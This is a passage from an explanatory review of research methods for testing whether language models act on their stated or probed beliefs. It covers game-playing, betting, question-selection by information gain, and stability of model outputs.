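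The models' average scores were 0.39 to 0.53, against a chance level of 0.36 to 0.38, but scores differed greatly between games. The table gives the share of actions that were best responses in three of the games, with the chance level in brackets.

| Model | Kuhn poker | Leduc poker | Liar's Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.63 (0.50) | 0.62 (0.47) | 0.44 (0.14) |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 (0.50) | 0.58 (0.46) | 0.09 (0.13) |
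| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.67 (0.50) | 0.55 (0.48) | 0.18 (0.11) |

Qwen was most consistent in Liar's Dice relative to chance, even though its share of best responses was lowest there. The game offers up to 12 legal moves, and few of them are best responses, so a random player rarely picks one. Without the chance levels, a reader would conclude that Qwen was least consistent in this game.

Near-ties do not seem to explain the low scores. When the researchers counted payoffs within 0.01 as tied, Qwen's overall margin over chance fell from 0.18 to 0.15, Mistral's rose from 0.07 to 0.10, and OLMo's stayed at about zero. This tolerance would still miss cases like the call that costs 0.04 of a chip, so close decisions may account for a little more of the inconsistency.

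The models' belief errors of 0.25 to 0.29 were also higher than the 0.17 to 0.18 of an agent that never updated its starting belief. This comparison favours that agent, because many decisions came before the opponent had acted, when the starting belief was still correct. At later decisions in a hand, the models' errors were 0.420 to 0.428, compared with 0.417 to 0.491 for the agent that never updates. At those decisions, OLMo and Mistral did about as well as if they had ignored the opponent's moves, and Qwen did slightly better.

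### Play that ignores the position

A player that always guesses 5 will match its belief whenever it believes 5 is the most likely number. To detect this, Kingston and colleagues grouped decisions that offered the same legal actions and checked whether the model's choice ever changed with the rest of the prompt.

The test covered 60 combinations of model, game and opponent. With the temperature at 0, 46 of these had enough variety to check whether the model's choice changed with the position. In 8 of the 46, the equilibrium strategy's preferred action didn't change either, so constant play wasn't a mistake. In 10 of the other 38, the model's choice never varied with the position. In 8 it varied in every group of decisions, and in 20 it varied in some groups but not others. In Leduc poker, for example, Mistral always made the same choice from a given set of legal actions, whatever cards it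 saw.

The researchers then recalculated the margin using only combinations in which less than half of the play was constant. It was 0.19 for Qwen, 0.17 for Mistral and −0.04 for OLMo. These figures may reflect the games as much as the models, because all four of Mistral's remaining combinations were Kuhn poker and all four of OLMo's were Liar's Dice. Mistral's increase from 0.08 overall therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it follows its beliefs well when its play responds to the game.

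The researchers withheld belief scores that can't be interpreted and gave a reason for each. They withheld a score if there were fewer than 30 usable decisions, if the model never saw two different positions, or if the posterior changed while the model kept giving the same action and the same belief. This left 123 of 180 scores. The rule keeps cases in which the belief changes but the action doesn't. Those scores should count, because a model that moves most of its probability from 5 to 2 and still guesses 5 is inconsistent.

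When the researchers raised the temperature to 0.2, the number of combinations with completely constant play fell from 16 out of 46 to 5 out of 50, while belief-action consistency barely changed, at 0.402 to 0.535. At temperature 0, the system always takes the most probable action, so a model whose probability of betting is 0.9 with a king and 0.6 with a jack will bet every time and seem to ignore its card. Sampling can create the opposite impression, because a model that does ignore its card will sometimes choose differently by chance. A tester can check whether the card affects the model's choices by repeating each prompt and seeing whether the choices differ more between prompts than between repeats of one prompt.

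The wording of the prompt also mattered. In an earlier version of the experiment, Mistral's play in Kuhn poker was completely constant and OLMo's mostly varied. In the later version, the pattern was reversed. Constant play therefore depends on the prompt and temperature as well as the model.

Kingston and colleagues also gave the models a running summary of earlier hands as memory, with or without a transcript of recent ones. At temperature 0, constant play became less common in 9 of the 13 pairs of model and game where the researchers could test for a decrease. Mistral's share of constant play in Leduc fell from 1.00 to 0.17 with the transcript. At temperature 0.2, constant play became less common in only four pairs. Any longer prompt might make play less constant, and the researchers did not test one padded with irrelevant text. Memory did not bring actions into line with beliefs, as consistency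 between the two stayed between 0.35 and 0.55 throughout.

The researchers' main caveat is that some of the inconsistency may come from the prompts. Only the belief request told the models to assume an unexploitable opponent. It also gave three steps for updating beliefs, which the models may not have followed when they played. The researchers plan to repeat the experiment with matching prompts.

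### Dividing a loss between the action and the uncertainty

Even a perfect reasoner loses most of its guesses in the noisy game, because two answers leave a lot of uncertainty. A tester can separate this unavoidable loss from the loss caused by a bad choice. *Regret* is the difference between the payoff of the best action in the true state and the payoff of the action taken. Averaged over the model's belief, it has two parts:

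expected regret = belief-action gap + value of perfect information

The *belief-action gap* is the highest expected payoff of any action minus the expected payoff of the action taken. The *value of perfect information* is how much more the model could expect to earn if it learned the state before acting. A model that states the posterior and guesses 7 has a gap of 4/14 − 1/14 = 3/14. Knowing the number would guarantee a point, so the value of perfect information is 1 − 4/14 = 10/14. The expected regret is their sum, 13/14. If the same model guesses 5, the gap is zero and the expected regret is 10/14, all of it due to uncertainty.

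Both parts depend on the model's own belief, so a model that is certain the answer is 7 and guesses 7 has no expected regret, even if 7 is wrong. The split should therefore accompany a measure of belief error.

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this split to gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model. The model saw a text map of a nine-by-nine grid and moved one cell at a time. It had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. For each of 3,194 decisions, the researchers compared the move the model made after reasoning with the move it made when forced to answer at once.

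They trained probes on the model's activations to read the beliefs used in this calculation, rather than asking the model for them. These beliefs were about its position, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. They had no direct measure of how much the model valued each outcome, so they used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which finds the values that make the observed choices most probable.

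| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After reasoning, the model's moves fitted the decoded beliefs and values much better, although the decoded beliefs had higher entropy, meaning they were more spread out. Total regret fell by only 0.10 because the larger value of perfect information offset half the improvement in the gap. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning improved the choice of action without sharpening the model's estimate of where it was.

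That conclusion is tentative because the uncertainty in the decoded belief may come from the probe. The model was given the whole map, so nothing about its position was hidden. The probe identified the exact cell for 34.8% of positions left out of its training before the model reasoned and 13.1% afterwards, perhaps because the last few tokens of a long chain of reasoning carry less information about the map. If the model's own belief about its position was correct and certain, all of its regret would belong in the belief-action gap.

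The inferred values raise a similar problem. In held-out positions with four possible moves, they predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards. The researchers also fitted them separately for the two conditions, so 0.467 and 0.268 may not be on quite the same scale. In the guessing game, the tester can avoid this problem by setting the payoffs.

Other results from the study don't depend on the split. In another set of grids, the researchers trained the same kind of value model on the activations to predict either the language model's own moves or the optimal ones. Accuracy was 45.4% for the language model's own moves and 96.0% for the optimal moves. The activations therefore contained enough information to find a good move, even though the language model often made a different one. In three cases, the language model walked into a wall but correctly answered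 in a separate call that the way was blocked. The researchers picked these cases from a small set of failures, so the cases show that such errors happen but not how often.

### When the model settles on its move

Okcu and colleagues stopped the model at up to 80 points in its reasoning and forced it to name a move, to see when a choice forms. The model's preferred move changed about six times per decision on average. In the median case, it stopped changing 49% of the way through the reasoning, with about 520 tokens left. When the text contained a clear statement of the final choice, the preference had almost always settled before that statement.

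The later reasoning is not necessarily wasted, because the researchers identify the settling point in hindsight. Even when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, it later switched 8.9% of the time.

If these changes of mind came from corrected beliefs, the model's reports about the map should have changed at the same moments. The researchers checked this with six yes-or-no questions about nearby walls, the key and the door. Of 682 changes of preferred move, only 14 coincided with any answer becoming correct or incorrect. Reports were 82.8% correct before the settling point and 83.0% correct after it. But a model can change its move without correcting any of these beliefs, since it may know where every wall is and still need time to work out that the route to the left is shorter. The questions did not test beliefs about routes, so these results don't show that the changes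 were unrelated to what the model had worked out.

To test what could change the move, the researchers then took the map from one decision and added part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. When they forced an answer, the move that fitted the borrowed reasoning had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with only 0.13 to 0.17 for the move the model had originally made on that map. The effect was about as strong with the first tenth of the borrowed reasoning as with nine-tenths of it.

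The researchers could change the model's move by adding a single sentence saying that its second choice was the correct move. The model switched to that choice every time when the move it would otherwise have made had a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the move in only 9.6% of cases.

Editing the activations worked much less well. When the researchers pushed the activations of the last 12 or so reasoning tokens in a direction associated with a particular move, the model chose that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than when they pushed in a random direction. Replacing all of those activations with ones from another decision produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases. Okcu and colleagues warn that other edits might work better. The text experiments are also limited, because the borrowed reasoning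 describes a different position. It may change the model's belief about where it is, and the new move may follow correctly from that belief.

Suppose a tester copies the conversation after the model has finished reasoning, then asks for its belief in one copy and its action in the other. The model has probably settled on its action before it states a belief, and the shared reasoning may make the two answers more likely to agree. Copying the conversation before the reasoning begins avoids this, but the model may then reason differently in each copy.

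### Acting on what a probe finds

Sobotka and colleagues estimated that their three open models would have earned more in about 95% of the repeated games by acting on the beliefs that probes could decode. They calculated the best response to the decoded estimate of the opponent's strategy and compared its payoff with the payoff from the model's own choice between A and B.

Llama 3.1 70B's own play earned 34.4% of the possible improvement over random choice. Acting on its decoded belief would have gained 96.2% of the remaining improvement. The models would also have earned more by acting on the beliefs they stated, so the result doesn't depend on probes.

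This is strong evidence of bad choices, but weaker evidence that the models failed to use their beliefs. The researchers drew the payoffs at random between 0 and 10. If the draws were independent, then in about half of such games one action pays more whatever the opponent does. The paper's example prompt is one of these games. Action A pays 4.2 or 4.4 points, depending on the opponent's choice, and B pays 9.6 or 7.9. B is the best response whatever the model believes about the opponent, so a model that plays A has failed to compare the payoffs, which is a different error from failing to act on its belief.

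A tester can deal with this by reporting the payoff of an agent that always assumes the opponent is equally likely to choose A or B. Only the payoff above that agent's shows the benefit of a good belief. Alternatively, the tester can keep only games in which the best response changes with the belief, as in the guessing game.

Part of the loss came from a bias towards the letter A. When A was the best response to the decoded belief, the models often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when B was the best response, they gave B much less, even if the belief clearly favoured it. The researchers swapped the labels and found that the bias followed the letter, not the option listed first. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt made the choices between A and B more balanced but did not reliably raise payoffs.

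Sobotka and colleagues shifted the model's activations towards a different hidden fact, such as a stronger card in the opponent's hand, and checked whether its action probabilities moved closer to those it had when that fact was true. They did so about 70% of the time in the repeated games, where chance is 50%, but only about half the time for gpt-oss-20b in the card game. The result in The Chameleon was also at chance, probably because the method for secret words was crude. The models' actions may depend on their beliefs even where the effect is weak, because the probe's direction may capture only part of the information the models use.

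The bias and the lost payoffs may already be shrinking. With GPT-5.4 mini, which is newer than the three open models, the gap between belief and action largely disappeared in games with two actions but returned when the researchers added a third. Decisions with several options are therefore a better test of recent models, because a good score on a two-option decision may only show that the task was easy.

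### Bets and challenged answers

Researchers can also compare a model's beliefs with its actions by asking it to bet on real events. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) did this in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*. They asked seven models for the probability of future events, using 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. In a separate request, they gave the models $100 and asked them to bet at prices set by the site's forecasts. The models included Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2024 or 2025.

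Nobody knew the correct probabilities, but a bet can still be a best response to a stated one. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and a bet that pays $1 costs $0.50. If it wants as much money as possible on average, it should bet the whole $100 on "yes". The researchers also used a logarithmic goal, under which each further dollar matters less as the model gets richer. The best bet is then a fraction of its money equal to

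(belief − price) ÷ (1 − price)

which is 0.1 ÷ 0.5 here, or $20.

A model that is bad at arithmetic could bet the wrong amount, so the researchers also checked whether it bet on the side its stated beliefs favored. No model chose that side more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their stated beliefs more often than not. With the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the best amount than a bet of zero.

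As a control, the models bet on a fair coin at prices of 0.25 and 0.75. All except Gemma 2 9B always chose the right side, so most could compare a known probability with a price. Some still bet the wrong amount. The coin prompt may have contributed to this, because one of its examples shows a bet of $13.30 where the logarithmic rule gives $40.

The printed examples suggest another explanation for the bets on real events. The belief request doesn't mention the market price, while the betting request states it and tells the model to form its own estimate first. The price reflects many people's forecasts, so a sensible model might revise its belief after seeing it. Suppose the model said 0.3 and the price is 0.45. If it revises its belief to 0.4, it should bet less but still bet on "no". Moving part of the way toward the price therefore can't by itself explain a bet on the wrong side.

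The inconsistency could arise because the model formed a new estimate before betting. In one version of the belief request, the model had to answer true or false at once, and the researchers took the probabilities of the two tokens as its belief. When it bet, however, it was allowed to reason first. The example in the betting prompt also recommends a bet on "yes", which may have biased the models toward that answer. The inconsistency isn't just random noise in the betting, because a model's choice of side under one goal had a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.90 with its choice under the other.

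Pal and colleagues also tested whether models keep their answers more often when they are more confident. They asked a question, told the model that its answer was wrong, and recorded whether it changed the answer. They divided the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated the rank correlation between a group's confidence and how often the model kept its answers. A correlation of 1 means that the model kept a larger share of its answers in each group than in any less confident group, and −1 means the reverse.

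GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44, averaged over four sets of questions. Llama 3.1 8B's score depended heavily on how the researchers measured its belief. On a set of short factual questions, it looked almost perfectly inconsistent (−0.89) when they took its confidence from token probabilities, but fairly sensible (0.64) when they took it from how often it repeated the same answer.

This test is also less strict than the betting test. It has no payoffs, so there is no best response, and the score depends only on the order of the groups. A model that keeps 50% of its least confident answers and 59% of its most confident ones could score a perfect 1. A better test would specify how reliable the challenger is, so the tester could calculate how far the model's confidence should fall.

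### Why an action and a belief may disagree

Suppose a model states the correct posterior in every game, then guesses 7 whatever the posterior is. It may work out the belief only when asked, and guess out of habit. Preferring the letter A is one such habit, and playing the same way whatever the cards is another. A tester can look for habits by renaming the options, such as by replacing the numbers with eight colours. If the model's preferred option changes with the labels, the model did not base its guess on the evidence. The tester can also write the model's own stated belief into the prompt. If the model then guesses 5 or 6, it can act on the belief but was not doing so before.

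Alternatively, the guess may follow an unstated belief, which would fit Yamin and colleagues' finding that diagnostic choices reflected information missing from the stated probabilities. If the unstated belief were usually more accurate than the stated one, actions would fit the posterior better than the stated belief. Kingston and colleagues compared the two and found that Qwen's margin over chance was 0.19 against the posterior and 0.18 against its stated belief. The other two models also had similar margins on both. So there is little evidence that these small models were acting on a much more accurate belief than the one they reported, though they may have been acting on a different wrong belief.

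The tester can look for such a belief by offering the model bets. After the same two answers, the model could choose between a point if the number is 5 or 6 and a point if a wheel with a known chance of winning stops on a winning space. A model that acts on the posterior should bet on the number as long as the wheel's chance is below 4/7. If it switches to the wheel at 0.3, it is acting as if "5 or 6" had a probability of only 0.3. Since both bets give either one point or nothing, a dislike of risk can't explain the switch. The tester can repeat this for other sets of numbers. If one distribution fits all the chances at which the model switches, the model is acting on a belief that it doesn't report. If no distribution fits them all, no single belief explains its choices.

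The model may also have a goal other than scoring points. It might vary its guesses to be less predictable, which can help in poker but not against a computer that has already picked a number. The tester can state the payoff more plainly, or raise the reward for a correct guess, and see whether the model starts to choose 5 or 6. Inferring the model's goals from its behaviour, as Okcu and colleagues did, is riskier because a habit can look like a goal. Before any reasoning, their model had a strong tendency to move right. A tester who explains moves by the value of the next cell may conclude that the model assigns a higher value to cells on the right, and would then no longer count the habit as a mistake.

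Finally, the disagreement may come from differences between how the tester asks for the belief and how they ask for the action, as it may have in the card games and the betting study. A tester can use the same text for both requests up to the last line, allow the same amount of reasoning, and ask for each output several times. If two statements of belief from the same position differ as much as the belief and the action seem to, the disagreement is noise. None of these studies tested all four explanations on the same decisions. They show that many models from 2024 and 2025 make choices that don't fit their stated or decoded beliefs, but they don't establish that the right belief was active when the models chose and that they failed to act on it.

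## Checking whether the model asks useful questions

In the noisy guessing game, the model guesses only once but chooses a question on every turn before that, and a bad question wastes the turn even if the model's beliefs are perfect. The tester can't judge a question by its answer, because the answer depends partly on luck. For example, after a "yes" to "is it above 4?", asking "is it above 6?" narrows the search a lot if the answer is yes and hardly at all if it's no. The usual measure averages how much the question would narrow the search over both possible answers, so the tester can calculate it before the computer replies.

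### Information in bits

*Entropy* measures how much uncertainty a distribution contains. It is

the sum over all states of P(state) × log₂(1 ÷ P(state))

Entropy is zero when the number is known and 3 bits when eight numbers are equally likely. The *expected information gain* of a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer. Suppose the model first asks, "Is it above 4?" After either answer, four numbers have a probability of 0.20 each and four have 0.05 each, so the entropy is 2.722 bits and the question's expected information gain is 3 − 2.722 = 0.278 bits.

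A shortcut gives the same result for any yes-or-no question. Write h(x) for the entropy of an event with probability x, which is x log₂(1 ÷ x) + (1 − x) log₂(1 ÷ (1 − x)). The gain is then

h(probability of hearing "yes") − h(probability of a false answer)

The first term is the uncertainty about the computer's answer, and the second is the part of that uncertainty that comes from the noise. For "is it above 4?", the gain is h(0.5) − h(0.2) = 1 − 0.722 = 0.278. For "is it above 6?", the probability of a "yes" is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35, so the gain is 0.934 − 0.722 = 0.212.

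| Point in the game | Question | Bits if answers are always true | Bits if 20% are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | above 4? | 1 | 0.278 |
| start | above 6? | 0.811 | 0.212 |
| start | is it 8? | 0.544 | 0.127 |
| after "yes" to "above 4?" | above 4? (again) | 0 | 0.182 |
| after "yes" to "above 4?" | is it even? | 1 | 0.278 |

Repeating a question gives no new information if answers are always truthful, because the reply will be the same. When answers are noisy, the first "yes" may have been false, so a second reply still carries information, though asking whether the number is even would provide more. Repeating a question can also increase the model's uncertainty, because a second reply of "no" cancels the first "yes" and returns the entropy to 3 bits.

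These scores also need to be compared with chance. A player who opens with "is it above k?" and picks k at random from 1 to 7 gains 0.211 bits on average. A model that opens with "is it above 6?" gains 0.212 bits, which is 76% of the best possible score but about the same as chance.

The gain also depends on the belief used to calculate it. Suppose the computer always tells the truth, and the model has been told that the number is above 4 but still states a probability of 1/8 for every number. If it asks "is it above 4?" again, the expected gain is zero bits under the correct posterior but one bit under the model's stated belief. The model's belief is wrong, but its question is sensible given that belief. If the model had stated the correct posterior and then repeated the question, the mistake would be its choice of question. Calculating the gain under both beliefs lets the tester distinguish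 these cases.

### Questions turned into programs

In the number game, a program can easily work out which numbers fit a "yes" answer. This is harder when the model can ask anything in ordinary English. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) solved this in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* by using a language model to translate each question into a short Python program.

Their game, Collaborative Battleship, has a Captain who hunts for ships hidden on an eight-by-eight grid and a Spotter who can see the whole board. On each turn, the Captain either fires at a square or asks the Spotter a yes-or-no question, up to a limit of 40 shots and 15 questions. The researchers ran each question's program on a sample of boards consistent with what the Captain had seen, giving more weight to boards that agreed with the Spotter's earlier answers. The probability in the formula was the weighted share of boards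 for which the program returned "yes". They assumed that 10% of answers were wrong, based on GPT-5's accuracy as Spotter, so no question could be worth more than 1 − h(0.1) = 0.531 bits.

The expected gain was zero for 18.5% of Llama 4 Scout's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's, meaning the Captain's information already settled the answer. GPT-5 and the 42 human players rarely asked such questions. These figures may undercount wasted questions, because the formula assumes that the Spotter's errors are independent and so assigns a positive gain to repeating a question. A Spotter that misunderstood a question once may well misunderstand it again.

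To improve the questions, the researchers had each model propose up to ten and used a program to choose the one with the highest expected gain. The share of worthless questions fell to 0.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 1.2% for GPT-4o. Across the models, the average gain per question rose by up to 0.227 bits. The best result was about 0.50 bits, or 94.2% of the ceiling.

Better questions alone raised the two weaker models' scores by only 0.021 to 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards hitting ships and penalises missed shots. Grand and colleagues suggest that these models could not turn the answers into good shots. When a program also chose the shots and decided when to ask and when to fire, Llama 4 Scout's score rose from 0.367 to 0.764 and GPT-4o's from 0.450 to 0.782. Llama 4 Scout's win rate rose from 8% to 82% against the human players and from 0% to 67% against GPT-5.

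Those wins are weak evidence of Llama 4 Scout's own judgment. In the full version, the program held the belief, picked the question and aimed the shots, while the model only proposed questions and translated them into code. The researchers worked out the winner afterwards by comparing how many shots two players had needed on the same board, so extra questions carried no penalty, and GPT-5 and the humans left almost half of theirs unused. GPT-5 gained no significant benefit when a program chose its questions or shots, perhaps because GPT-5 already chose them well.

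### Bad questions or bad conclusions

A player can lose because it gathered poor evidence or because it drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) designed a game that separates these two causes (*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*). The game has four buttons, and each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three buttons unavailable in each round, and then names the biased button. Only that final answer counts towards success.

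The researchers calculated the best strategy exactly. In every round, the player should press the available button that is most likely to be the biased one, and at the end it should name the most likely button overall. This strategy succeeds in 67.8% of games. Pressing the most likely button again also brings the most information here. If the first press shows red, that button's probability of being the biased one rises from 0.25 to 0.375. Pressing it again then gives 0.133 bits of information on average, compared with 0.090 for any other button.

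Guiomar and colleagues split a player's lost performance into two parts by imagining a perfect reasoner who sees the results of the player's presses and names the most likely button. The *sampling loss* is the gap between the optimal player and this reasoner, and the *inference loss* is the gap between this reasoner and the real player. The optimal player would succeed in about 68% of games, and a perfect reasoner with the evidence gathered by the 46 humans who finished the experiment would succeed in 66.5%. The humans succeeded in 60.8%, so they lost 1.5 percentage points through their choice of buttons and 5.8 through their conclusions.

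| Player | Sampling loss (points) | Inference loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 7.3 | 15.6 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, low | 7.4 | 22.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, high | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Grok 3 mini, low | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Grok 3 mini, high | 4.5 | 2.0 |

Whether the models lost more points to inference or to sampling depended on how much they reasoned. Across the eight models tested at both low and high effort, all from 2025, inference loss averaged 13.8 points at low effort and sampling loss averaged 8.1. At high effort, inference loss fell to 2.9 points but sampling loss fell only to 5.1, so poor choices of button caused more of the loss. Grok 3 mini was an exception because its inference was already good at low effort.

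A loss of 5.1 points is large for this game, which limits how many points a player can lose through bad sampling. At low effort, GPT-5 chose buttons almost without regard to the evidence and still lost only 7.3 points that way. The models may also have had a slight disadvantage, because they could waste a round by naming an unavailable button, while the humans' screen did not allow it. The main pattern held without the games that included such mistakes, with more reasoning still reducing inference loss by 10.4 points and sampling loss by 3.9.

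The models also did not simply spend too little effort on choosing a button. At the high setting, gpt-oss-20b used roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens on each sampling round and 2,000 to 5,000 on the final answer. The researchers tested only one version of the game, so the balance between the two losses could change with different probabilities or more buttons.

### The true answer's probability over time

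Twenty Questions has no fixed list of secrets, but a tester who knows the secret can record the probability the player assigns to it after every turn. Changes in this probability are closely related to information gain, as the noisy number game shows. Suppose the secret is 5 and the player first asks, "Is it above 4?" A true answer raises the probability of 5 from 0.125 to 0.20, an increase of 0.678 bits on a base-2 logarithmic scale. A false answer lowers it to 0.05, a decrease of 1.322 bits. The average change is 0.8 × 0.678 − 0.2 × 1.322 = 0.278 bits, which equals the expected information gain. Over many games, the average change for a player with correct beliefs therefore matches the expected information gain of its questions. In a single game, one false answer can hide the effect of several good questions.

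Filbry and colleagues tracked this probability in games of Twenty Questions about animals and compared it with that of a Bayesian agent that chose its own questions. As in ProteinWorld, all five models without reasoning finished at least 30 percentage points behind the agent. In Twenty Questions, the weaker models' final accuracy was close to zero. Reasoning narrowed the gap considerably for the three models that supported it.

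That improvement does not show that reasoning models ask better questions. Their beliefs also became more consistent, so they could have given the right animal a higher probability after asking the same questions. A tester can separate the two effects by adding a player that sees the model's questions and the answers to them but updates by Bayes' rule. The gap between the model and this player comes from the model's beliefs, and the gap between this player and the Bayesian agent comes from the model's questions. Filbry and colleagues computed the posterior for such a player but used it only to measure belief error.

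The evidence from the other two games is mixed. GPT-5 asked few worthless questions in Battleship, but it was compared with different models, which may be weaker in other ways. In the button game, where the researchers changed only the amount of reasoning, the choice of evidence improved modestly.

### Keeping the belief in outside software

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, tried to improve a model's questions by taking most of the bookkeeping away from it. Before each question, their software does the following:

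1. It asks the model for a varied list of possible secrets.
2. It has the model check each one against every earlier answer, removes any that don't fit, and gives the rest equal probability.
3. It asks the model for several candidate questions.
4. For every secret on the list, it gets the model's probability of each answer to each candidate question.
5. It calculates the expected information gain from these probabilities and asks the best question.

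The probabilities in the fourth step help the software avoid vague questions. The researchers illustrate this with a game about famous people. The answer to "Is this person European?" has 0.97 bits of uncertainty, and only 0.17 bits would remain if the person's identity were known, so the question provides 0.80 bits of information about who the person is. Whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal has 0.89 bits of uncertainty, but 0.88 bits would remain, so that question provides only 0.01 bits. Software that scored questions only by how evenly the answers split would rate the two about equally.

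Choudhury and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things. BED-LLM raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points on average compared with asking the model for an informative question. The table gives GPT-4o's success rates, each with a standard error of about 3 to 5 points.

| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
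| asked directly for a question | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| wrote down its thoughts first | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| BED-LLM, but the model picked the question | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| BED-LLM without the check against earlier answers | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| full BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |

In the fourth row, which omits the check, the list contained secrets that earlier answers had already ruled out, and for animals and things the result was much worse than asking the model directly. Calculating information gain exactly doesn't help if the calculation starts from a bad belief. The third row suggests that GPT-4o was also poor at recognising the best question on a list, even when the software supplied a good set of possible secrets.

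In a 2026 re-test, Filbry and colleagues found that newer models may not need this software. They rebuilt BED-LLM and ran it on two versions of Gemma 4 and on Qwen3.6 35B. They also gave the same models a single prompt with reasoning switched on. With the single prompt, the models did about as well throughout the game as they did with BED-LLM, and sometimes better.

The software may be unnecessary, but the re-test still used its method. The prompt instructed the models to list up to ten animals that fitted all the answers, propose up to ten questions, calculate the expected information gain of each and ask the best one. Choudhury and colleagues' plain prompt did not include these instructions. The result therefore shows that these models can carry out the procedure when a prompt describes it, but not whether they would use it unprompted or how much of the improvement came from the instructions.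 The re-test also covered only animals, the easiest category for GPT-4o.

Even if the software no longer improves play, it shows the tester which secrets are still under consideration and the value of each candidate question. With the single prompt, the tester sees only the question unless the model's reasoning is available. Filbry and colleagues recommend keeping an explicit record of the belief so that people can inspect it and it stays the same across conversations.

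### When the most informative question is not the best

Expected information gain counts all reductions in uncertainty equally, but a player who has to name one number benefits only from an answer that could change its guess. Suppose the noisy game is again at the point where 5 and 6 each have a probability of 2/7 and the other six numbers have 1/14 each, and the model may ask one more question before it guesses. "Is it 5 or 6?" has an expected gain of 0.273 bits but leaves the model's chance of guessing correctly at 2/7, or about 0.29. After a "yes", 5 and 6 are still equally likely, and after a "no", no other number is more likely than they are. "Is it 5?" has an expected gain of only 0.230 bits but raises the chance of a correct guess to 0.46, because the model can guess 5 after a "yes" and 6 after a "no".

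In this position, "is it odd?" is better than both, because it brings the full 0.278 bits and also separates 5 from 6. But the most informative question is not always a good one. Imagine a truthful computer that picks 1 or 2 with probability 1/4 each, and each number from 3 to 7 with probability 1/10:

| Only question before the guess | Expected information gain | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
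| is it 1 or 2? | 1 bit | 1/4 + 1/10 = 0.35 |
| is it 1, 3 or 4? | 0.993 bits | 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.50 |

A yes-or-no question can provide at most one bit of information, so a player who always chooses the most informative question will ask the first. That player gains 0.007 bits but loses 0.15 of a point on average.

With more turns left, the first question would be less of a mistake, since the player could separate 1 from 2 later. The best choice therefore depends on how many turns remain, which a one-step calculation ignores. Grand and colleagues acknowledge that their strategies, which look at most one step ahead, may not be the best over a whole game. They also point out that exact planning over many turns quickly becomes impractical.

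In a game this small, a program can work backwards from the final guess. It finds the best guess for every possible position after the last answer, then the best last question for every position before that, and so on. Guiomar and colleagues used this method for the button game. It lets the tester score each question by how much it reduces the chance of winning, assuming perfect play afterwards. In larger games, information gain may be the only practical measure, and a question that falls a few thousandths of a bit short of the best should not count as an error.

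## Designing a test of a stabilising prompt

A language model can give different answers to the same request. People who build products on a model therefore sometimes add a *stabilising prompt*, an instruction or extra context meant to make the outputs vary less. In the noisy guessing game, the prompt could be "give steady answers and do not change your mind without a strong reason". A tester has to check whether the outputs become steadier and whether they stay as accurate.

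### Four kinds of stability

A model's outputs can be stable across repeated runs, different wordings, conversation turns, and the addition of irrelevant text. A model may be stable in one of these ways but not another, so the tester should measure each separately.

The usual measure of agreement across repeated runs is the share of pairs of runs that match. If a model guesses 5 in nine of ten runs and 6 in the other, 36 of the 45 pairs match, so its agreement is 0.8. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter measure that counts an input only if every run agrees, so the input above would score zero. The paper applies this measure to both the raw text and the extracted answer, since "5" and "the answer is 5" mean the same thing.

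Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency by comparing whether runs succeed instead of comparing their answers. Their score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 for a model that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. In the number game, if the secret is 5, a model that guesses 1, 2 and 3 in three runs would get a perfect consistency score because it fails every time.

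To test the effect of wording, the tester checks whether answers differ more between equivalent versions of a request than between repeats of one version. Rabanser and colleagues divide the accuracy on reworded prompts by the original accuracy, which misses any change that leaves accuracy the same, such as a switch from 5 to 6 when the two are equally likely. The versions also have to be equivalent. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) compared two requests to rank genes, one stressing statistical significance and the other effect size. Riasat acknowledges that this difference may explain some of the difference in the answers.

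Stability across turns is harder to interpret. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small models choose A or B for ten rounds and measured how often each player changed its action from one round to the next. A player that chooses A with a fixed probability p, independently each round, switches at a rate of 2p(1 − p), which is never above one half. But when the players could not send messages, 91.5% of those running on Qwen 2.5 7B switched every round. These players got the worst possible stability score, although their moves were easy to predict.

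The researchers also split the expected switching between two rounds into two parts:

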